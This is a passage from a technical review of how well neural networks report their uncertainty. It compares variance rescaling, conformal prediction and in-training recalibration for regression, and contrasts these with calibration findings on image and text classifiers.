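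| Faithful, rescaled | 84.8 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 1.66 |
| Averaged held-out variance outputs | 88.6 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 1.40 |
| One held-out variance output using all layers | 81.7 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 1.00 |
| Split conformal | 80.2 | 89.9 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 1.00 |
| Locally adaptive conformal | 79.5 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 98.9 | 1.11 |

The rescaled networks with the ordinary NLL cover too many targets at the 90% level and too few at the 99% level. Rescaling by a single factor can produce this combination when a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose a network reports the same spread for every house, but its errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros for 95% of houses and 80,000 for the other 5%. The large errors raise the mean square, so rescaling sets the reported standard deviation to about 26,500 euros. The 90% intervals are then too wide for most houses and cover 94%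 of sales overall. The 99% intervals cover only 98%, because they are far too narrow for the other 5% of houses.

The factor thus gets the average squared error right but can't correct the shape of the distribution. Conformal prediction doesn't assume a shape, and the coverage of both conformal versions was within half a percentage point of every nominal level.

Intervals could reach correct coverage without a separate variance for each input, and learning one made them only slightly narrower on average. When the researchers adjusted the averaged variance outputs to reach exactly 90% coverage, the mean interval width was about 1% below that of split conformal prediction, although the median interval was 11% narrower. This adjustment used the test results, so a user could not make it in practice.

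The evidence undermines the strongest form of the overfitting account, in which a network that fits its training data too closely must be overconfident. The same predictions can have intervals that are far too narrow or about right, depending on which data are used to set the width. Overfitting still matters because it makes the training errors misleading, and it can make even well-calibrated intervals wider than those of a better-fitted network.

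### Penalties during training or repair afterwards

Some researchers try to prevent miscalibration during training by adding a penalty that grows as the PIT values of the training examples move away from a uniform distribution. The penalties on the mean and variance that Wong-Toi and colleagues studied instead limit how complicated the fitted functions are.

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared such penalties with post-training repair on 57 tabular datasets. Their networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and output either a mixture of three Gaussians or 64 quantiles. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, 15% for the repair and 10% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits.

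For all three types of network, repairing the intervals after training gave a significantly lower probabilistic calibration error (the mean absolute gap) than the penalties did. Adding a penalty to a network that would also be repaired did not significantly improve calibration and tended to make the predictions worse.

Stronger penalties improved calibration but worsened the CRPS, so the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest calibration error without raising the CRPS by more than 10% on validation data. This limit restricted how much the penalties could improve calibration in the comparison, and it partly explains why they often did less damage to the overall quality of the predictions. For mixtures trained with the NLL, the penalties improved calibration without significantly worsening the CRPS, the NLL or the sharpness.

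Repairing the intervals can worsen the NLL even when it improves coverage. Recalibrating by counting PIT values produces a stepped distribution with no probability density between the steps, so targets that fall there make the NLL infinite. Joining the steps with straight lines still raised the NLL considerably, while a smooth curve raised it much less. Whether a repair appears to help therefore depends on the score used, as Wibbeke and colleagues also found for other recalibration methods.

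To isolate the effect of reusing the training data, Dheur and Ben Taieb also calculated the correction from the training examples, which let them train on 80% of the data instead of 65%. The resulting distributions were significantly narrower than those corrected on held-out data, and their calibration was generally worse, as the noise-level account predicts. These corrections still tended to give better calibration than the penalties, so the penalties must have some weakness besides reusing the training data.

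### How many of the 57 datasets were miscalibrated?

The same study gives contradictory accounts of how many datasets were miscalibrated. Dheur and Ben Taieb report a p-value of zero for most of the 57 datasets, meaning that none of the 10,000 simulated scores of a calibrated model was as high as the network's. But they also report that their test rejected calibration on only 11 of them, after a Holm correction at a threshold of 0.01.

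The Holm correction compares the smallest of the 57 p-values with 0.01/57, or about 0.00018, and the rest, in increasing order, with progressively looser thresholds. Zero is below every threshold, so if most of the p-values are zero, the test must reject calibration on at least 29 datasets. Replacing zero with 1/10,001, a common convention for simulated p-values, makes no difference, because 0.0001 is also below the strictest threshold.

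So one of the two statements must be wrong. The graphs of the simulated scores support the larger count, since the researchers describe many datasets where the network's score exceeded every simulated one. The 11 might be the number of datasets on which the test did not reject calibration, but this is not clear from the paper.

A rejection also doesn't show that a network was overconfident. In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) reused the same 57 datasets and found that repair made the predictive distributions narrower overall, from which they conclude that their unrepaired networks were underconfident. They stopped training at the lowest validation NLL, which is usually before the variance collapses.

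They also identified 13 datasets that may not suit regression, because in each, more than half of the targets take one of the ten most common values. A smooth predictive distribution can't match such data exactly, and the mismatch can raise the calibration error even without overfitting.

### Building the repair into training

In their 2024 paper, Dheur and Ben Taieb try to keep the calibration of a repaired network without the loss in NLL. At each training step, they calculate the PIT values of the current batch, fit a smooth correction to them, and minimise the NLL of the corrected distribution. This lets the network adapt to the correction as it learns. Because these batches are training data, the researchers fit another correction on held-out data at the end.

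They compared this with an ordinary network repaired after training and with an unrepaired network that received the held-out examples as extra training data. Their method had a lower NLL than either on most datasets and about the same calibration error as the other repaired networks. Its CRPS was not significantly different. The advantage was greatest when the network output a single Gaussian and shrank when it output a mixture of ten Gaussians, suggesting that the correction mainly makes up for an unsuitable distribution shape.

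The extra step roughly doubled the time per batch for these small networks. The added time does not depend on network size, so it would matter less for large ones. *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Dheur, 2025) presents this training method as a remedy for the worse NLL that typically results when training and repair are separate.

### What held-out data costs

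Examples set aside to repair the intervals can't be used to train the mean. The resulting loss of accuracy is small for a large dataset but can be serious for a small one. In experiments by Wong-Toi and colleagues, the network trained on only half the data, with the other half reserved for conformal prediction, made worse predictions on three of six datasets.

Simple repairs need few examples, however. For one molecular energy, Jordahn and colleagues found that their averaged variance outputs beat the rescaled mean-variance networks with only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the number used for training. The true requirement is probably higher, because they had already used the full held-out set of 10,000 to help decide when to stop training the mean.

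Many users already keep validation data for choosing the network and can reuse it to calibrate the intervals. This saves examples but weakens the conformal guarantee, which requires that the held-out data played no part in that choice.

### Errors that remain for particular inputs

A repaired network can have the right coverage overall and still be overconfident about some inputs. Suppose a network predicts the correct standard deviation for flats but half the correct one for villas, and each makes up half of all sales. The mean squared z-score is 1 for flats and 4 for villas, so the repair multiplies every variance by 2.5, which increases every standard deviation by 58%. The 90% intervals then cover 99% of flats and 81% of villas. Overall coverage is 90%, but the villas' intervals are still too narrow, and the flats' intervals, which were right before the repair, are too wide.

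Conformal prediction has the same limitation because it guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. Applying it separately to flats and villas would solve this problem, but each group would need its own held-out examples, and the user would have to know which groups matter. Dheur calls coverage for specific inputs a key challenge for conformal methods. With a finite dataset, they can't guarantee it for every possible input without further assumptions, because most inputs never appear in the held-out data.

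### When the new data differ

All of these repairs assume that new examples resemble the held-out ones. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested what happens when they don't. They assembled eight image datasets whose test images differ from the validation images. Two of the datasets are synthetic, and they added four variants of these, including two baselines without any shift.

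They trained image networks with five common methods, including quantile regression, a mean-variance network and an ensemble of five such networks. They applied a conformal correction to each method so that its 90% intervals covered exactly 90% of the validation targets. On the two baseline datasets, coverage on the test images was also very close to 90%, so the correction worked when the data distribution stayed the same.

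In one shifted dataset, the networks learned to count cells in microscope images containing 50 to 150 cells, then were tested on images containing 1 to 200. Coverage of the mean-variance ensemble fell to about 59%. If the test counts were evenly distributed and coverage stayed at 90% for counts between 50 and 150, the intervals contained only about 27% of the counts outside that range. When the researchers kept the test counts the same and narrowed the training range in steps from 1–200 to 50–150, coverage fell with each step.

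No method reached 90% on any of the six real datasets:

| Task | Difference between validation and test data | Test coverage of nominal 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Brain tumour size | Different scans | 82–89% |
| Heart chamber volume | Smaller volumes in validation, larger in test | 60–80% |
| Skin lesion size | Austrian and Australian images | At most about 82% |
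| Cell nuclei in tissue images | Different hospitals and procedures | Mostly 55–70% |
| Building area in aerial images | American cities and a rural European area | At most about 81% |

The conformal guarantee did not apply here, because an error on an Australian skin image is not equally likely to take any place in a ranking of errors on Austrian images. Held-out data can reveal the mistakes a network makes on familiar inputs, including those due to overfitting, but not the mistakes it will make on unfamiliar ones.

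Gustafsson and colleagues also had networks withhold predictions when an image looked unlike the training images. The best of these methods had better coverage than the others but were still overconfident on many of the datasets.

A variance learned from held-out data does not reliably increase for unfamiliar inputs either. Jordahn and colleagues tested their QM9 networks on 10,000 molecules from another collection. They paired molecules at random, one from each collection, and counted how often the unfamiliar one received the higher variance, which would happen half the time by chance. For the internal energy at 0 K, it did so in 71% of pairs when the variance was learned from held-out data and in 91% when it was learned during training. For the energy of the highest occupied orbital, the figures were 87% and 68%. They did not measure interval coverage on the unfamiliar molecules.

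## How far the findings on classifiers carry over

Hamilton and colleagues cite research on classifiers to support their claim about larger regression networks. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a house will sell within a month. For each house, it gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, called its *confidence*. The classifier is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and overconfident if they are right less often.

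The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $n$ test examples into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of examples in bin $m$. A classifier that gives every house 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of 10%. Like most regression scores, ECE hides the direction of the error, and a useless confidence can earn a perfect score. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a network that replaces every confidence with its overall accuracy. Its ECE is zero, for the same reason that always predicting the citywide distribution of house prices is calibrated.

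### The 2017 experiments

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network with a 1998 design and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.5%.

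They then varied four factors separately. ECE grew substantially as they added layers to networks with 64 filters per layer, and it also grew as they added filters to 14-layer networks. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to stabilise training, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of the 110-layer network, and calibration kept improving as the penalty was increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these trends are causal.

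Their explanation is a form of the overfitting account, in which a network's probabilities overfit while its classifications keep improving. A classifier's NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower this loss further only by becoming more confident. In a 110-layer network, the NLL on test images got worse for the rest of training after a cut in the learning rate at the 250th pass through the data, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

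### Newer and larger classifiers

Four years later the link with size looked weaker. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Several new families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, though, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE. In one comparison of two Vision Transformers, the larger network had a lower error rate than the smaller one (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% against 1.0%).

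Differences between families were larger than size could explain, and the amount of pretraining data didn't explain them either. After recalibration, the ECE of one network was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues also warn that the number of bins can reverse a conclusion. For one family, ECE rose with classification error at some numbers of bins and fell with it at others, so the binning problem that Pernot found in ENCE affects classifiers too.

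Some newer classifiers are underconfident. The usual ECE doesn't show this because it takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) removed the absolute value so that the sign shows the direction. Nine of their 13 ImageNet networks were underconfident, including most of the transformers, while three older convolutional networks were overconfident. The network with the largest ECE, 17.4%, was underconfident.

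In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same with three recent architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, all pretrained on a larger image collection. The table compares two of their results with the older ones and with a measurement from *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026). The last column gives the ECE after temperature scaling, a correction that adjusts all confidences with one number.

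| Network | Test images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, 2017 study | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, 2017 study | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision Transformer, 2025 study | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, 2025 study (underconfident) | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, 2026 study | ImageNet | 12.8% | 4.0% |

The two ResNet-152 networks have the same depth and classify the same kinds of images, but one has more than twice the ECE of the other. The most likely reason is that they were trained differently, though the binning may differ too.

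Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but listed architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four medical imaging datasets, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. One known cause of underconfidence is *label smoothing*, which trains the network towards, for example, 90% for the right category instead of 100%. Minderer and colleagues trained the same network with different amounts of smoothing and found that more smoothing lowered its confidence. After they rescaled the confidences, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated.

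ECE still rose with network size in some 2026 measurements. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) tested a family of pretrained text classifiers and found an ECE of 0.076 at 17 million parameters and 0.158 at a billion on one public suite of tasks. The larger models were nevertheless better at ranking their own answers from most to least reliable. All of them were overconfident on tasks absent from their training data. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), ECE was 0.013 for an image classifier with 22,000 parameters and 0.110 for one with 1.2 million. The paper attributes much of the small network's low ECE to its mean confidence (42.5%) happening to be close to its accuracy (41.7%), which gives a low ECE even if individual confidences are poor.

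How often a network sees each training example seems to affect its calibration more than its size does. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) summarises recent work as showing that large networks trained in a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning them with repeated passes over a smaller dataset makes them miscalibrated.

### Fresh data against repeated data

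In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, using 100 passes over 10,000 images. Early on, ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although the test error was still above 20%. By the end, training error and training ECE were close to zero, but test ECE had risen nearly to the level of the test error. Networks that received new images in every pass kept a low test ECE.

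Across several architectures, they found that networks were calibrated on their own training data, and that the gap between test and training ECE was no larger than the gap between test and training error. They present these as empirical patterns with exceptions and leave the exact scope open.

Of the findings on classifiers, this is the closest parallel to the noise-level account, in which a network's reported spread also matches its errors on training data but not on new data. But the classifier pattern concerns the difference between the two errors, whereas the coverage of a regression interval depends on their ratio, so even a small difference can leave an interval far too narrow. If a network's typical error is 2,000 euros on training houses and 10,000 on new ones, its nominal 90% intervals cover only about 26% of new sales, even if 10,000 euros is small compared with the prices.

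### Small models, and models beyond interpolation

The group that proved the result on quantile regression has also applied the estimation-error account to classifiers. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability with the S-shaped *sigmoid* function. They generated the data from a logistic model, so the fitted model had exactly the right form. With 2,000 examples and 100 features, it was still overconfident at every confidence level.

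They proved that for large datasets the gap between confidence and accuracy is proportional to $d/n$, the number of features divided by the number of examples, when that ratio is small. As with quantiles, errors in opposite directions do not cancel, because the sigmoid flattens out towards 100%. If the model gives a group of houses a score of 2.2, which means 90% confidence, and the true score is 1 higher for half of them and 1 lower for the rest, the true probabilities are about 96% and 77%, an average of 86%. The fitted scores are also too extreme on average, which adds to the gap.

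The result extends to any symmetric S-shaped curve that bends downwards over its whole upper half. For a curve that first bends upwards, Bai and colleagues constructed a case of underconfidence, but it appeared only for predicted probabilities between 50% and 51%. They also repeated their artificial-label test from quantile regression. On five categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, a linear classifier was overconfident on the real labels and more so on labels drawn from a linear model. Their classification and regression findings match closely, and they support each with a theorem, simulations and a check on real inputs.

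Their logistic model ties the number of parameters to the number of input features, so it can't show what happens when only the model grows. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, varied the two numbers separately with a random-feature classifier. They fixed the data at two examples per input feature and added hidden units. With almost no penalty on the weights, overconfidence peaked at the interpolation threshold, where outcomes that the model gave a 75% probability happened only half the time. Beyond the threshold, calibration improved as the model grew.

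Choosing the penalty that minimised the error rate removed the peak in the error but left a peak in the overconfidence. Choosing it to minimise the loss gave better calibration, and the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew. Applying temperature scaling to the most accurate classifier calibrated it to within about 0.1 percentage points, with no peak.

The recovery beyond the threshold probably depends on keeping some penalty. Without one, once a linear boundary separates the training classes, training can always lower the loss by enlarging the weights, and the predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1 at any model size. The predicted variance of a mean-variance network without penalties can collapse in a similar way. Baek and colleagues' parallel result for regression comes from a Bayesian model, whose reported variance cannot collapse. Neither result covers networks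 that learn their features.

### One output or two

A classifier's score determines both its answer and its confidence. If the score is positive the answer is yes, and the further it is from zero the more confident the answer. Jordahn and colleagues point out that this limits overconfidence near the boundary between two classes. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then at a distance $r$ from the boundary the confidence can be at most

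$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Lr}}.$$

With $L=2$ and $r=0.5$, this limit is 73%. A mean-variance network has no such limit because its variance is a separate output that can be tiny everywhere, no matter how smooth the network is.

Suppose two similar flats sold for 290,000 and 330,000 euros. If a classifier correctly predicts which of them sold for more than 310,000 euros, its predicted probability must pass through 50% for some flat between the two, which expresses complete uncertainty about that flat. A mean-variance network can instead raise its predicted price smoothly from 290,000 to 330,000 euros and give a standard deviation of 1,000 euros throughout.

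The protection weakens if training makes the score steeper. With $L=20$, the limit at the same distance is 99.995%. The protection also applies only near a boundary, so it doesn't help with noisy labels far from one.

Two other differences make extreme overconfidence easier in regression. A classifier's loss can't fall below zero, and it falls by less and less as the network becomes more confident in the right category. Raising that category's probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by 0.095, and going on to 99.9% lowers it by only 0.009. When a regression network predicts a target exactly, each halving of the standard deviation lowers the loss by the same amount, without limit.

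The damage to calibration also has a ceiling. A classifier that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so one that is right 97% of the time can be off by only three percentage points. A regression network whose variance has collapsed covers almost none of its targets even if it predicts them to within 3%. The ceiling also means that a fully confident classifier's ECE falls whenever its accuracy improves, including on the second descent of a double-descent curve. Regression intervals of zero width get no such benefit from better predictions. (The NLL has no ceiling in either case, because one confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large.)

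### How accuracy hides a fit to noise

Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of house sell within a month. A classifier that has fitted noise and gives each of these houses a 99% chance of selling within a month still makes the best possible prediction, that the house will sell in that time, so its accuracy stays at 70%. But its expected log loss is 1.39, compared with 0.61 if it had given 70%. Errors affect accuracy only when they move the probability across the 50% boundary, which is how Guo and colleagues could find that accuracy improved while the probabilities got worse.

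Squared error is more sensitive to overfitting than classification error, since any noise that moves the predicted price adds to the error on new houses. When the overfitting is nearly benign, though, a regression network can still have low test error while being overconfident. In the medical imaging study, test error was still falling after the reported variance had become too small, which is the regression version of the 2017 finding. Overfitting can also raise a classifier's test error, as Mallinar and colleagues found when some training labels were flipped.

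### Temperature scaling and variance scaling

Guo and colleagues' repair, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a network's scores by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out data. If $p_k$ is the original probability of category $k$, the new one is

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

With two categories and $T=2$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The answer never changes, because the ranking of the categories stays the same.

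The variance scaling that Levi and colleagues proposed is the same operation as temperature scaling. Raising a Gaussian density to the power $1/T$ and rescaling it to a total probability of 1 gives a Gaussian with the same mean and $T$ times the variance, so $T$ is their factor $\gamma$.

Temperature scaling and variance scaling also fail in similar ways. In the 2026 ImageNet test, temperature scaling left an ECE of 4.0%, compared with 1.8% for a more flexible curve, and variance scaling left the 99% intervals of Jordahn and colleagues' networks too narrow. Making the correction too flexible is worse, because it overfits the held-out data. Guo and colleagues fitted a correction with about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images, and it raised the deep network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Jordahn and colleagues' most flexible variance network also overfitted its held-out molecules.

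Both repairs also assume that new data resemble the held-out data. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other damage. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling made EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than it was with no repair. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so the repair raised its confidence, and the corruption then reduced its accuracy. Regression intervals that a repair has narrowed could likewise be too narrow for data that differ from the held-out data.

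Temperature scaling also helps in deciding when to stop training. Berta and colleagues split a classifier's loss into *calibration error*, the part that the best possible correction of the probabilities would remove, and *refinement error*, the part that would remain. When they trained an image classifier, the two errors were lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, which gave a smaller test loss across several kinds of data.

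Regression losses can be split in the same way, into calibration error and the error that remains after recalibration. Rescaling the variance removed most of the age network's NLL, so most of that loss was calibration error. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons stopped training too soon, and the same conflict between the two parts may be the reason.

### Tested counterparts and analogies

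| Finding on classifiers | Evidence in regression | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Wider networks are more overconfident under the same training | Coverage fell from width 64 to 512 on six datasets | Tested |
| Deeper networks are more overconfident | The main size experiments all used two hidden layers | Analogy |
| Less weight decay worsens calibration | Weaker penalties led to variance collapse | Tested |
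| Batch normalisation worsens calibration | No matching comparison | Analogy |
| Probabilities get worse while answers improve | Variance became too small while test error was falling | Tested |
| Small models of the right form are overconfident | Theorem, simulations and survey data for quantiles | Tested |
| Calibration recovers beyond interpolation | Theory for Bayesian random-feature models | Partly tested |
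| One held-out number repairs most of the fault | Variance scaling, with errors left in the tails | Tested |
| Large pretrained networks can be underconfident | No matching comparison | Analogy |
| A smooth classifier is unsure near a boundary | Mathematical contrast only | Analogy |

One experiment could test both depth and batch normalisation by training quantile networks with 2 to 32 layers, each with and without batch normalisation, and stopping them all at the same training error. If coverage still differed, depth or normalisation would have an effect beyond a closer fit to the training targets. Measuring both ends of the interval would show whether any shortfall came from intervals that were too narrow or from shifted predictions.

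The missing evidence on pretraining matters most, because so many current networks start from a pretrained model. The chemistry models that Jordahn and colleagues repaired do not provide it, since the researchers fitted the variance afterwards. A regression version of the car and truck experiment would take little compute. One group of mean-variance networks would train on 10,000 simulated houses for 100 passes, and the other would train on a million different houses once. In the second group, each sale is new to the network when it trains on it, so the variance is fitted to errors as large as those on new houses. If the noise-level account is right, coverage in the second group should be roughly correct at every network size, while overconfidence in the first should grow with size. Fine-tuning the second group on a few hundred real sales would show whether the overconfidence returns, as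 it does in classifiers.

An experiment could test the smoothness argument by treating the same sales as a classification task. One network would learn to give a probability for each of 100 price bands, each 10,000 euros wide, and another with the same hidden layers would learn to give a mean and a variance. Both can overfit, since the first can put all its probability on one band. The test would use flats that lie between two similar training flats with different prices. If the argument is right, the first network should spread its probability over both prices, while the second should give a narrow interval in the middle.

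Testing whether the recovery beyond interpolation carries over to regression requires the sweep over network widths with simulated targets and a known noise level. A classifier should also be trained on the same inputs to predict whether the price is above the median. This would show whether overconfidence peaks at the same width in the classifier and the regression networks, and whether the classifier recovers at larger widths if the regression networks do not.
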